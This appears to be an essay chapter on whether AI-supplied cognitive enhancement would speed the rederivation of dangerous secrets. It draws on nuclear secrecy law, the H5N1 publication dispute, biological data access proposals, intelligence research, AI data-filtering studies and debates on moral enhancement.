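In the last case every fact is already public, and people are safe only because nobody has connected the right ones. Saying nothing takes little effort and can work for a long time against someone who might stumble on the link, but it works badly against an organised search. If medicine had 10,000 topics, they would form about 50 million pairs. A reader who checked a thousand pairs a day would need 137 years to get through them, while a thousand such readers would need 50 days.

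### Born secret

Information about nuclear weapons falls under a stricter law than the classification order of 2009, which doesn't cover what outsiders work out for themselves. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, or its use for energy, except what officials have declassified. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* explains that such information is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment somebody conceives of it. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that the government doesn't have to show that anyone classified the information or leaked it.

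This is a direct legal answer to rederivation. A physicist who works out a bomb design alone, from public sources, may not publish it.

The government tested the doctrine in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer with no security clearance. An editor asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials instead offered to help rewrite the secret parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

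In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb because he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster by steering it away from dead ends. He accepted that capable people can work out secrets without seeing classified documents, citing the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. He also accepted that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry.

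Warren's best evidence was a mistake French physicists made in the late 1930s while working on the chain reaction. They failed to take full account of an elementary idea, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Evidently, very able people can share a simple error for some time, and a hint from outside would correct it. Warren also noted that 26 years after the first American explosion, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb. This is weaker evidence that secrecy works, since by his own account most countries also lacked the industry to build one.

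The court orders stayed in force for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Other publications then printed the information, the government dropped its case, and Morland's article appeared in November, as EBSCO recounts. Warren had expected the case to reach the Supreme Court, but it never did.

By then the lawsuit had probably confirmed part of the secret. Warren's public findings stated that the article was more accurate and detailed than anything in print. A foreign designer choosing between several theories could learn that Morland's was worth pursuing. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. Government lawyers told the court that some of their sealed filings were more sensitive than the article, according to the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*.

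The doctrine can't stop anyone from thinking, and someone planning mass murder would ignore it. It could still be useful because most people who find a dangerous fact aren't murderers. In the earlier waiting-time example, the average wait for a harmful finder fell from 200 years to 20 partly because some finders would publish the secret. A law that stopped them from publishing would restore the longer wait, but only if they obeyed it wherever they lived, and a physicist abroad has less reason to fear an American court.

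### The influenza papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets as a rough stand-in for people, and H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it.

According to official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended in December 2011 that the papers give their general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The US government, which the board advises, agreed and began planning a way to send the details to people with a legitimate need for them. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted an idea hazard to avoid a data hazard.

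The World Health Organization brought 22 people together in February 2012 to read the papers in full and in redacted form. Some of them observed that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing, because the methods weren't new. The group also saw no practical way to share the details with laboratories all over the world while keeping them confidential. It agreed that redaction wasn't viable for these two papers.

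The advisory board changed its mind at the end of March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications. The government agreed in April, and both papers had been published by late June.

After the researchers clarified their results and the board saw new unpublished data, the majority concluded in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help officials watch for dangerous strains. These reasons differ from the argument that scientists would have rederived the details anyway. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse. Both sides wanted the government to build a system for sharing sensitive results with selected people.

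Enhancement would strengthen one objection to redaction, the WHO group's. In 2012, "knowledgeable scientists" could fill the gaps in a redacted paper. If more people could reason as well as those scientists and learn the subject quickly, redaction would hide the details from fewer readers.

### Disclosures that stayed selective

Some scientists have managed to withhold part of what they found. In 2013 a laboratory that diagnosed botulism in infants reported an apparently new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The researchers left out its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed to wait for it until there was a treatment. A clever reader could not deduce the sequence from the published reports because it is largely arbitrary.

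After the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States, the genome scientist Harold Garner and his team thought of a way to mark laboratory microbes so that investigators could trace them. Garner worried that publishing the method would help attackers evade detection, so he described it only in a paper for a few government agencies. In the 1990s, US Army scientists accidentally made a virus that resisted a potential treatment, and they destroyed it. Outsiders know of these cases only because the people involved later mentioned them, so there may be many more.

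In the last two cases, a small team made the decision before journals or committees were involved. *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research* (Imperiale and Relman, 2017) quotes the board's later warning that limiting access to findings is difficult once a study is complete, and argues that some risky experiments shouldn't happen at all.

### Restricting biological data by risk

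Imperiale and Relman explain that US policy allows officials only to leave fundamental research unrestricted or to classify it. Several proposals from 2026 try to create an intermediate option.

The most detailed proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), is meant to keep AI developers from training models on the most dangerous pathogen data. It sorts data into five levels. Anyone could use level 0, which includes the vast majority of biological data. Level 1 would require managed access with a record of who used the data, and level 2 would require accredited users. Level 3 would require approval of the intended use, and level 4 would add screening beforehand. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave.

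The restrictions would cover only new data, because data already public cannot be recalled. An independent board would write the rules, and scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed this kind of control, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that advocates want most biological data to stay open. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would apply similar tiers to AI tools, with checks on whether users are legitimate. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, also proposes managed access, but part of his complaint is that American biological data are too scattered and incompatible for researchers to use well.

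Restricting data has an advantage over restricting ideas because better reasoning may not make up for missing measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that living things are too complicated for anyone to predict reliably from genes alone how a virus will behave, so somebody has to measure it, which takes money and skill. Some evidence that missing data matters comes from AI, where models did worse on virus-related tasks when developers left certain viral data out of training.

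The proposal would fail if the assumption were false, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it would need revising if models learned to generalise well enough from the data that stay open. A sufficiently enhanced biologist would create the same problem, and might also be able to make the measurements herself. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* argues that the controls could gain meaningful time but that nobody is running the experiments to confirm this.

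Data access controls could also slow people down when speed matters most. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the early days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which should help only after officials have recognised the outbreak.

### Costs that grow with ability

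A good reasoner can learn where to look from a refusal, such as when an AI answers a thousand of a doctor's questions but declines one. Suppose a dangerous result lies in one of 1,000 equally likely lines of research, and a refusal narrows the possibilities to ten. The table gives the average time one person would then need to find it.

| Time to check one line | Without the refusal | After the refusal |
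|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10,000 years | 110 years |
| 1 year | 500 years | 5.5 years |
| 1 week | 10 years | 5.5 weeks |

Refusing the slowest person is harmless, because they would not finish the search either way. A refusal makes a hopeless search feasible for the person who needs a year per line. The fastest person would probably have found the result without it, but much later. Enhancement may therefore make a safe refusal dangerous. The supplier could hide the result better by refusing a hundred lines instead of ten. This would raise the second person's average search time to about fifty years, but it would also withhold 99 harmless lines of research.

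Secrecy also keeps information from defenders. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium that made the supposedly new botulinum toxin, they found that existing antitoxin worked against it. Gregory Lewis and colleagues argued in 2018 that withholding the toxin's sequence had limited how many groups could work on a treatment, and that excessive caution can make a risk harder to assess. Secrecy loses more when the excluded researchers are more able, because they could have done more with the information.

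Müller (2006) makes a simple moral argument for secrecy in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*. He imagines that someone finds a way to kill all life on Earth at a stroke. Using it would always be wrong, so he concludes that spreading it is also wrong unless there is another reason to spread it. Defence can be such a reason, which weakens the argument, because people may need to understand an attack to stop it. However, that justifies telling the defenders, not posting the method online.

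The third drawback of suppression is that it draws attention. Morland's article was due to appear in a small magazine, but the government's lawsuit made it national news. After the influenza dispute, the journal *Science* devoted a whole issue to the virus and made it free to read (emptywheel, 2012). Such attention is more dangerous if more of the people it reaches can work out the missing details. But the famous cases make this problem seem more common than it is, because successful suppression gets little publicity. Garner, for example, kept his method quiet without a public fight and drew little attention.

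### When delay justifies a control

Warren argued that delay is worth having even if the secret is bound to get out. Other countries might get the hydrogen bomb eventually, he wrote, but there are times when "time itself may be very important". His example was Hitler's failure to deploy the V-1 and V-2 weapons early enough to affect the outcome of the Second World War.

A delay is plainly valuable if the danger has an end date, as in that example, where the war ended. But the knowledge of how to build a weapon stays dangerous until people can protect themselves from it. If nobody uses the extra time to build a protection, the catastrophe comes later. That delay is still worth something, since everyone gets to live through the years in between. However, a control that hides useful science also delays cures for those years, and that harm is certain even though the catastrophe may never come.

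The case for delay is much stronger if the time is used to develop a protection. Suppose a vaccine against some future weapon would take ten years to develop, and a secret would last 100 years on average without enhancement. In the waiting-time model, the chance that the secret lasts until the vaccine is ready is about 90 per cent. If enhancement makes the searchers nine times faster, the chance falls to 41 per cent, and at fifty times faster it falls below 1 per cent. Enhancing the vaccine's developers too would recover part of the loss (see "Enhancing defenders first").

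A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences took a similarly limited view of secrecy in 1982. As Imperiale and Relman describe its report, the panel preferred "security by accomplishment", meaning that a country stays safe by keeping its research strong, which depends on openness. It would have restricted unclassified findings only if they had a near-term military use, would give adversaries a short-term advantage, and weren't already known to adversaries. These conditions make sense for a control that can only delay adversaries. It can't delay an adversary who already has the finding, and if the finding will take decades to use, defenders already have that time to prepare.

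*The Progressive*'s case does badly by this standard, because nobody could have built much protection against hydrogen bombs in under seven months. The six months of the influenza dispute were somewhat better used. Researchers paused the riskiest experiments and the US government issued a policy for overseeing such work, though such rules would not stop an attacker. The botulinum researchers and their journal had the most sensible arrangement, which was to keep the secret until a treatment was available, but they had no quick way to let enough other laboratories find out that one already existed.

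## Whether enhancement can be confined to safe subjects

Premise 5 holds that nobody can provide most of the benefits people want from enhancement without also improving the reasoning people use to rederive secrets. Because better reasoning lets people work out such secrets sooner, a supplier might try to improve people's thinking only in subjects where there is nothing dangerous to work out, but under Premise 5 it could not do this and still provide most of those benefits.

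### The general factor of intelligence

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics. Children who did well in one tended to do well in the others, and they were also better at telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have since found positive correlations between nearly all mental tests, even ones as different as defining words, repeating numbers backwards and rotating shapes in the mind.

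Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, contributes to every test. In his model, a person's score is *a* × *g* + *s*, where *a* is how heavily the test depends on *g* and *s* covers everything specific to that test. On a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their *a* values, so tests with values of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. In a typical modern set of tests, *g* accounts for somewhat under half of the differences between people's scores, so people can still be especially good at one thing.

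A statistical factor need not correspond to any single mechanism in the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without one. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities and each test uses a random 400 of them. Two tests then share about 160 abilities and correlate at 160/400, or 0.4. A statistician would find a general factor in the scores although the mind contains no general ability. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that the correlations arise because separate abilities help each other grow, as when a child with a larger vocabulary learns more from a science book.

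How well a supplier could confine an enhancement to safe subjects depends on which explanation of *g* is right. If *g* reflects one mechanism, such as the speed of signals in the brain, improving it would improve reasoning about everything. In Thomson's model, the supplier could improve only the 400 abilities that one task uses, but a second task chosen at random would still get 40 per cent of the benefit, and a harmful task that resembles the first would get more. If van der Maas is right, an enhancement might start in one subject and spread to others over the years.

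The correlations also describe differences between people, so they don't show what would happen if someone changed one person's abilities. Households with more books may also own more cars, but giving a household books wouldn't increase the number of cars it owns. Brain damage can impair some mental abilities and spare others. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, yet his IQ stayed above average. Other injuries mainly affect the ability to do arithmetic or name animals. But these divisions follow the kinds of work the brain does, and none of them separates the helpful uses of chemistry from the harmful ones.

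### Training that stays in one subject

Training is much easier to confine. Psychologists seldom find "far transfer", an improvement in a skill unlike the one a person practised. Around 1980 Anders Ericsson and William Chase had a student, Steve Faloon, practise repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. He went from 7 digits to 79, partly by treating groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat about six.

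In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on training in chess, music and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). People who had trained sometimes did better on unrelated tests, but the gains shrank towards zero in better-designed experiments, especially those in which the comparison group had also done something engaging. Practising working memory mostly made people better at similar memory tasks.

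School is the best exception. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. Psychologists disagree about whether this is a gain in general ability or in the particular skills that the tests use. In either case, school covers many subjects, so it isn't an example of a general gain confined to one subject.

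The supplier could train a doctor in vaccine design, and the benefit would mostly stay within that subject, but she would gain only what an excellent course could give her. If it instead changed her brain so that she reasoned better in general, she would also reason better about weapons.

The dilemma isn't conclusive, because the research covers only the kinds of training that people have tried. An AI far more capable than any psychologist might find a method in between. But such a method would be harder to develop than general enhancement, because the supplier would need a way to tell whether it had worked. *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase, and that "intelligence" in practice means IQ because IQ is fairly easy to measure. To increase talent for making vaccines but not weapons, a supplier would need a test that distinguishes the two,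 which nobody has.

### A physician who designs vaccines

Suppose the AI solves that problem and can confine an enhancement to any subject. A physician asks to become much better at designing vaccines. The table lists in general terms some of what she would need.

| What she needs | Use in vaccine design | Use for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting findings from different fields | Finds leads that others missed | Works for any goal |
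| Understanding how the body recognises a microbe | Shows what a vaccine should imitate | Shows what immunity depends on |
| Predicting how a microbe will change | Keeps the vaccine effective | Shows what the vaccine might not stop |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Rescues a promising design | Rescues a harmful one |
| Planning trials and watching for side effects | Shows whether the vaccine is safe and works | Very little |

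Only the last row is mostly safe. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. The overlap is partial, and an attacker would also need materials and practical skills that a vaccine designer may never acquire. But some of the dangerous knowledge is part of vaccine design, so the supplier does not exclude it by confining the enhancement to that subject.

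Enhancement confined to safe subjects may be more useful than it looks. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Most of the intervening months went on testing and manufacture, although decades of earlier research had made such a quick design possible. Enhancing only a physician's ability to plan and run trials might therefore save months in the next pandemic. It would help much less with a virus such as HIV, for which researchers have spent four decades trying to design an effective vaccine without success.

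### Memory, faster learning and talent without technical interest

A supplier could also offer to improve a single mental ability, such as memory, that is narrower than general cognition but not tied to a subject. Molaison's case suggests that memory and reasoning are partly separable, so perhaps a drug or implant could improve one without the other. Much of medicine is remembering things, and a doctor who never forgot a drug interaction would be a better doctor.

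Memory does help with rederivation. Swanson could link fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome because he knew the papers on both. Someone who knows 100 specialised topics can look for connections among 4,950 pairs, and someone who knows 200 can look among 19,900, so doubling what a person can remember roughly quadruples the pairs. The person still has to see the connection, so better memory alone is probably less dangerous than an equally large gain in reasoning. Memory enhancement is therefore the best partial exception to premise 5 among the purely mental enhancements, but it would not satisfy people who want enhancement to produce new ideas.

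The danger of faster learning in one field depends on the field. If the student with the digits is any guide, a person who learned the violin ten times faster would still be an ordinary chemist and would pose no new threat. But a person who learned biochemistry ten times faster would soon join the trained people for whom premise 3 is closest to true, because they already have the practical skill and the laboratory. Limiting enhancement to one field would therefore work best in subjects where the supplier had little to fear anyway.

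The supplier could instead raise general cognition only in people with no interest in technical subjects, such as novelists, expecting that they wouldn't try to work out dangerous facts even though they could. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons to doubt this, though its author doesn't endorse all of them. Very intelligent people may be drawn to technical, puzzle-like work, some forms of enhancement may change people's interests, and money and status pull able people into fields they might not otherwise have chosen. A novelist can also take up chemistry later in life. The supplier could try to suppress that interest, but that would mean changing what she cares about, which is far more intrusive than withholding a fact. Relying on her existing interests is a way of choosing recipients (see "Choosing recipients and improving motives").

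### Removing a subject from an AI model

AI language models are the best available test of whether knowledge of one subject can be missing without affecting ability in others. Researchers can train two copies of a model that differ only in what their training data includes about viruses, which would be impossible to do with people.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained one model on all the text and another on what was left after removing every document that contained at least two of 6,178 terms related to dangerous biology. This filter removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent from a shorter final stage. The researchers tested the models with questions on related but harmless knowledge.

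| Test | All text | Filtered text | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted biology, choosing from a list | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Targeted biology, answers judged one at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |
| Everyday physical common sense | 76.4% | 75.7% | 50% |

On the second test, the filtered model did no better than guessing. Its average score on four general tests fell by only half a percentage point, and a gentler version of the filter raised the average.

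But the filter was crude. Fewer than half of the documents it flagged in a mixed test set were about the targeted knowledge, and its list of terms included "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells". It would remove much of what the physician reads. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a filter with a second check, which kept many harmless documents and was only slightly less effective at removing the targeted knowledge.

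The researchers then supplied some of the missing knowledge. They had another AI model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and let the filtered models read the relevant summary before answering. The models now did well, because they had lost the facts but could still understand and use them when given them.

This is encouraging for a company that serves models from its own computers, because it could let only trusted users connect the model to a library of sensitive facts. It is less encouraging for enhancement, because the physician's supplier would be giving her the ability that remained after filtering, not facts.

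O'Brien and colleagues weakened that ability using circuit-breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of a topic. The resulting models resisted answering even when given text containing the answer, which comes closer to removing the reasoning itself. However, none of the defences held when the researchers gave a model both further training and the text. Teaching the model false biology often raised its scores on the targeted questions instead of lowering them, possibly because even wrong text made the model more familiar with the subject.

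The models were weaker than others of their size, and the questions mostly tested recall rather than reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that a network can lack certain facts and keep its general ability, which is consistent with premise 5. A stronger reasoner might need only part of the summary, or none of it.

### How much ability reaches a removed subject

Roland and colleagues offer the strongest case against premise 5. They add small modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject. When the network trains on virology, the virology module always learns from the text, while the shared core learns from it only some of the time. The developer can then switch the module off, which removes most of the network's skill in virology. An 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language did almost as well on everything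 else as an ordinary model. Switching a module off worked about as well as never training the network on that subject.

Even so, a model can gain some ability in a subject that is missing from its training data. In a simpler experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed every story about deadlines. The resulting model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model could after 65 per cent of its training. Stories about deadlines share most of their words and plots with other stories, so a model learns a lot about them from the others.

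A subject with its own vocabulary and facts is much easier to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge but keep biology by cutting individual words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model needed only about a seven-thousandth of the computing to match their largest filtered model on medical text. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The filtering slightly lowered performance in biology, but not in subjects outside biology and medicine.

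The two experiments suggest that ability spills over more when the removed subject has more in common with the rest. Dangerous biology has much in common with useful biology. Rathi and Radford's boundary would also exclude the physician, since they removed medicine.

A third experiment measured what happens when a model becomes more capable overall, which is the closest these studies come to testing enhancement. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained narrow AI tools of increasing size on protein sequences instead of sentences. They trained some on all the data and others without viral proteins, then compared how well each predicted the effects of mutations.

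Larger tools made better predictions. For non-viral proteins, the filtered tools improved with size 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones. For viral proteins, which the filter had removed from their training data, they still improved about 36 per cent as much, although the uncertainty is large (13 to 60 per cent). Some of this improvement may have come from close relatives of viral proteins that this version of the filter left in the data.

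All three groups found that filtering puts larger models further behind unfiltered models of the same size. A developer can reasonably call that success, but for safety, the filtered model's own ability in the forbidden subject matters more than how far it trails. If a third of every improvement carries over to that subject, the filtered model keeps getting better at it and may eventually reach a dangerous level, though later than the unfiltered one.

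Barez and colleagues, who warned that a model may rebuild a removed ability from harmless material, say removal gets steadily harder as the target moves from single items of training data to knowledge spread over many documents, then to knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, and finally to abilities that come from combining basic skills, such as understanding language and reasoning. No particular document produces an ability of this last kind, so there is nothing obvious to delete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly lists filtering errors and the fact that harm depends on context among the difficulties of filtering, though it describes the method as effective against some capabilities.

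Barez and colleagues argue this but report no experiment in which a filtered model rebuilds a dangerous capability. The filtering studies don't refute the argument, because they measured how well models handled a subject's text, questions or proteins. None tested whether a strong reasoner could recover a missing result from the material that remained. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment in which a model identified Paris from its distances to other cities.

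### How far a model resembles a brain

The AI results show that premise 5 doesn't hold for every possible mind. A designer who controls everything a network learns, from the beginning, can make it much worse at one subject and leave the others almost unchanged, but nobody has that control over a person.

The best methods for keeping a subject out of an AI model shape the network while it first learns. Unlearning, which tries to remove a subject from a finished model, is much easier to reverse. An adult who asks for enhancement is more like the finished model, because she has already been educated. Embryo selection acts earlier, but genes influence how a brain grows and don't encode knowledge of particular subjects. Virology is little more than a century old, far too recent for evolution to have given it a separate brain region that a supplier could leave unenhanced.

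A person also keeps learning. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered tools further on the missing proteins and recovered the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, though the tools became slightly worse on other proteins. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the right data may be harder to get than the computing, since one public set of documents and test questions on dangerous subjects cost more than $200,000 to produce. The physician has an easier task, because she can fill a gap in her knowledge of viruses by reading a textbook, and enhancement would help her finish it sooner.

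A developer can make relearning slower. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that removed medical knowledge from the network. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than twenty times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The human equivalent would be a brilliant person who found one subject unusually hard to learn. Nobody knows how to produce such a person, and a doctor who wanted enhancement for help with medicine would be very unlikely to agree to have medicine made harder to learn.

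The comparison has other limits, which point in opposite directions. The filtered models were small and reasoned poorly, so they may understate how much a capable mind could reconstruct. Brains also have specialised regions that evolved over millions of years, and an AI that understood the brain well might find divisions that human scientists have missed. For the methods people can now imagine, though, premise 5 is probably true of the enhancement the physician wants, and false or unimportant for someone who wants only a better memory or a talent for the violin.

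### Narrow tools as a substitute

The physician could get some of the benefit without any change to her general reasoning. A protein tool like those Maiwald and colleagues studied can improve one step of her work by predicting how a mutation affects a protein, but it can't plan a project or notice that two fields have something in common. A supplier that keeps the tool on its own computers can also gate it like any other filtered service.

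Narrow tools have the vaccine problem too. The version without viral proteins is safer, but someone designing a vaccine against a virus needs a tool that can model viral proteins. Most of the measured loss in predicting the effects of mutations was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, partly because the unfiltered tools had made their best predictions there.

Unlike a brain, though, a tool can come in several versions. A supplier could give accredited vaccine laboratories the full version and everyone else a filtered one. For language models, Roland and colleagues' modules would reduce the compute needed to do this, since a single training run replaces a separate run for each version. In their experiment with five versions, this cut the training compute to a fifth. A biologist who lost her accreditation would also lose the virology module, whereas no supplier could remove a skill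 from her own head.

The drawback is that somebody has to foresee which steps need a tool. The physician may be stuck because she doesn't know what to ask, and a prediction about proteins won't help with that. A general AI that supplies answers could help in more of these cases (see "What an aligned AI could do short of refusing").

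## Choosing recipients and improving motives

A supplier that can't leave dangerous reasoning out of an enhancement can still choose who receives it. Premise 6 is that among many recipients, some would use a dangerous result or spread it. This would be false if the supplier could reliably pick trustworthy people or make its recipients more trustworthy.

### Persson and Savulescu's argument

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people cleverer is dangerous unless someone also makes them morally better. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend the argument against critics. It has five steps:

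1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Science lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up.
3. In a huge population a few people will want to cause such harm, unless moral enhancement is very widespread.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale needs scientific advances that nobody has made.
5. Until someone finds and applies it, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger.

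Moral enhancement here means strengthening the motives that lead people to act well, chiefly altruism and a sense of justice. Persson and Savulescu doubt that education will do this fast enough, so they want research into drugs and genetic changes that might.

Critics have often read the argument as a case for halting cognitive enhancement altogether, despite the qualification "in one respect". Persson and Savulescu reply that they never tried to settle whether it is good or bad overall. They have since speculated that technological development has been bad on balance since around the middle of the twentieth century, when it first gave people the means to destroy all life, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. Even so, they don't recommend a halt, because moral enhancement depends on science.

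### Harming and helping

The bioethicist John Harris calls the first step "manifestly absurd". Persson and Savulescu defend it by pointing out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd. Very few drivers ever get the chance to save as many, because several lives must be in danger and the driver must be in a position to save them.

Harris's best counterexample is the smallpox vaccine, which prevents deaths permanently. Persson and Savulescu answer that the global vaccination programme took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas someone who spread the disease deliberately could kill as many people much faster. They add that a life depends on countless conditions, so removing just one is enough to kill someone, while restoring one doesn't secure the rest.

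Charity is a harder case for them. They accept that most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives by donating over a lifetime, far more than almost any murderer kills. They reply that donors rely on aid agencies that other people built, and that a fair comparison would include imaginary agencies offering cheap ways to kill. But only the aid agencies exist, and a supplier has to decide based on the world as it is.

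So the first step is doubtful as a claim about what most people could do in a lifetime, but much more secure for the worst cases. Persson and Savulescu call making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever "Ultimate Harm". Nobody can do the opposite and guarantee worthwhile life forever, since a rescuer who stops one attack may face another the next day. Whether one enhanced person could cause harm on anything like that scale depends on premises 1 to 3, which this argument takes for granted.

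### The danger of not enhancing anyone

Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argues against the last two steps. If moral enhancement needs great scientific advances, then slowing science for safety also delays the enhancement that would make people safe.

Fenton also thinks that Persson and Savulescu undervalue what science offers. In 2008 they had compared scientific progress to a lottery that it would be "almost crazy" to enter, with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. She replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well, and is large for someone with a serious disease or a failing harvest. Refusing to enhance people could also destroy humanity if only enhanced scientists could solve a problem such as climate change in time.

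Persson and Savulescu ask why we can't pursue both cognitive and moral enhancement, using cognitive enhancement to speed up science and putting some of that science into moral enhancement. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but timing is still a problem. Enhanced researchers could start working out dangerous facts at once, while moral enhancement might take decades. Persson and Savulescu admit that it will take "quite possibly too much time".

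The dilemma is less severe for the aligned AI that could offer uplift, because it could do the research on moral enhancement itself before enhancing anybody, and could work on the climate too. Fenton's point about the benefits still applies, because every year the AI waits, people go without whatever enhanced researchers would have achieved beyond what the AI achieves.

### Whether better reasoning improves motives

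If intelligence made people kinder, cognitive enhancement would reduce the share of dangerous people while increasing everyone's ability. Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, argues that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. He thinks hostility to other races, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, which reasoning and education can correct.

Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century. According to an essay in Slate, the psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that this rise helped to reduce violence, because the ability to think abstractly also lets people take someone else's point of view.

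In 2012 Thomas Frisell and colleagues compared the test scores of about 700,000 Swedish men at conscription with their criminal records. Men with lower scores were more likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. The association was about half as strong when they compared full brothers, which suggests that family background explains part of it.

But most convictions for violence follow fights and assaults, which often involve poor self-control, unlike the actions of someone who spends years planning a mass killing. Slate's example of such a person is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a Harvard-educated mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs. The essay argues that people like him don't lack intelligence, and that some violent environmentalists already have accurate beliefs about the damage humans do. Enhancement might only make them better at killing. The essay is more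 optimistic about accidents, because people who make fewer reasoning errors should also cause fewer accidental disasters.

Persson and Savulescu accept that reasoning helps but say it can't be enough, because people often know what is right and fail to do it. Harris himself says that we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) gives the example of people near the psychopathic end of the spectrum, who may fully understand that they ought to help others but feel no wish to. Better reasoning would make such a person more capable without giving them the motive to help.

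### Whether wisdom comes with intelligence

Carter and Gordon (2015), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that Persson and Savulescu are wrong to treat cognitive and moral enhancement as separate aims. They say an enhancement is cognitive if it aims to make a person's mind flourish, which requires more than knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics so obsessively that he neglects his friends and can't make everyday decisions. He knows a great deal but lacks wisdom. Since most philosophers who write about wisdom think a wise person can't be wicked, anyone who aims at full cognitive enhancement is also aiming at moral improvement.

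They also argue in the other direction, that moral enhancement must improve some kinds of thinking. Morality requires emotions such as gratitude and compassion, and on many philosophical accounts these emotions contain judgements. To be grateful, for example, a person has to believe that somebody has done them a favour.

This may be right about the ideal, but it doesn't help a supplier much. Defining "enhancement" to include wisdom doesn't make a method that raises reasoning ability produce wisdom too. Carter and Gordon acknowledge that cognitive enhancement isn't sufficient for moral enhancement. More usefully, they suggest dropping the two labels and asking what each intervention is likely to do, including whether it would make people treat each other better and whether it would raise the risk from destructive technology.

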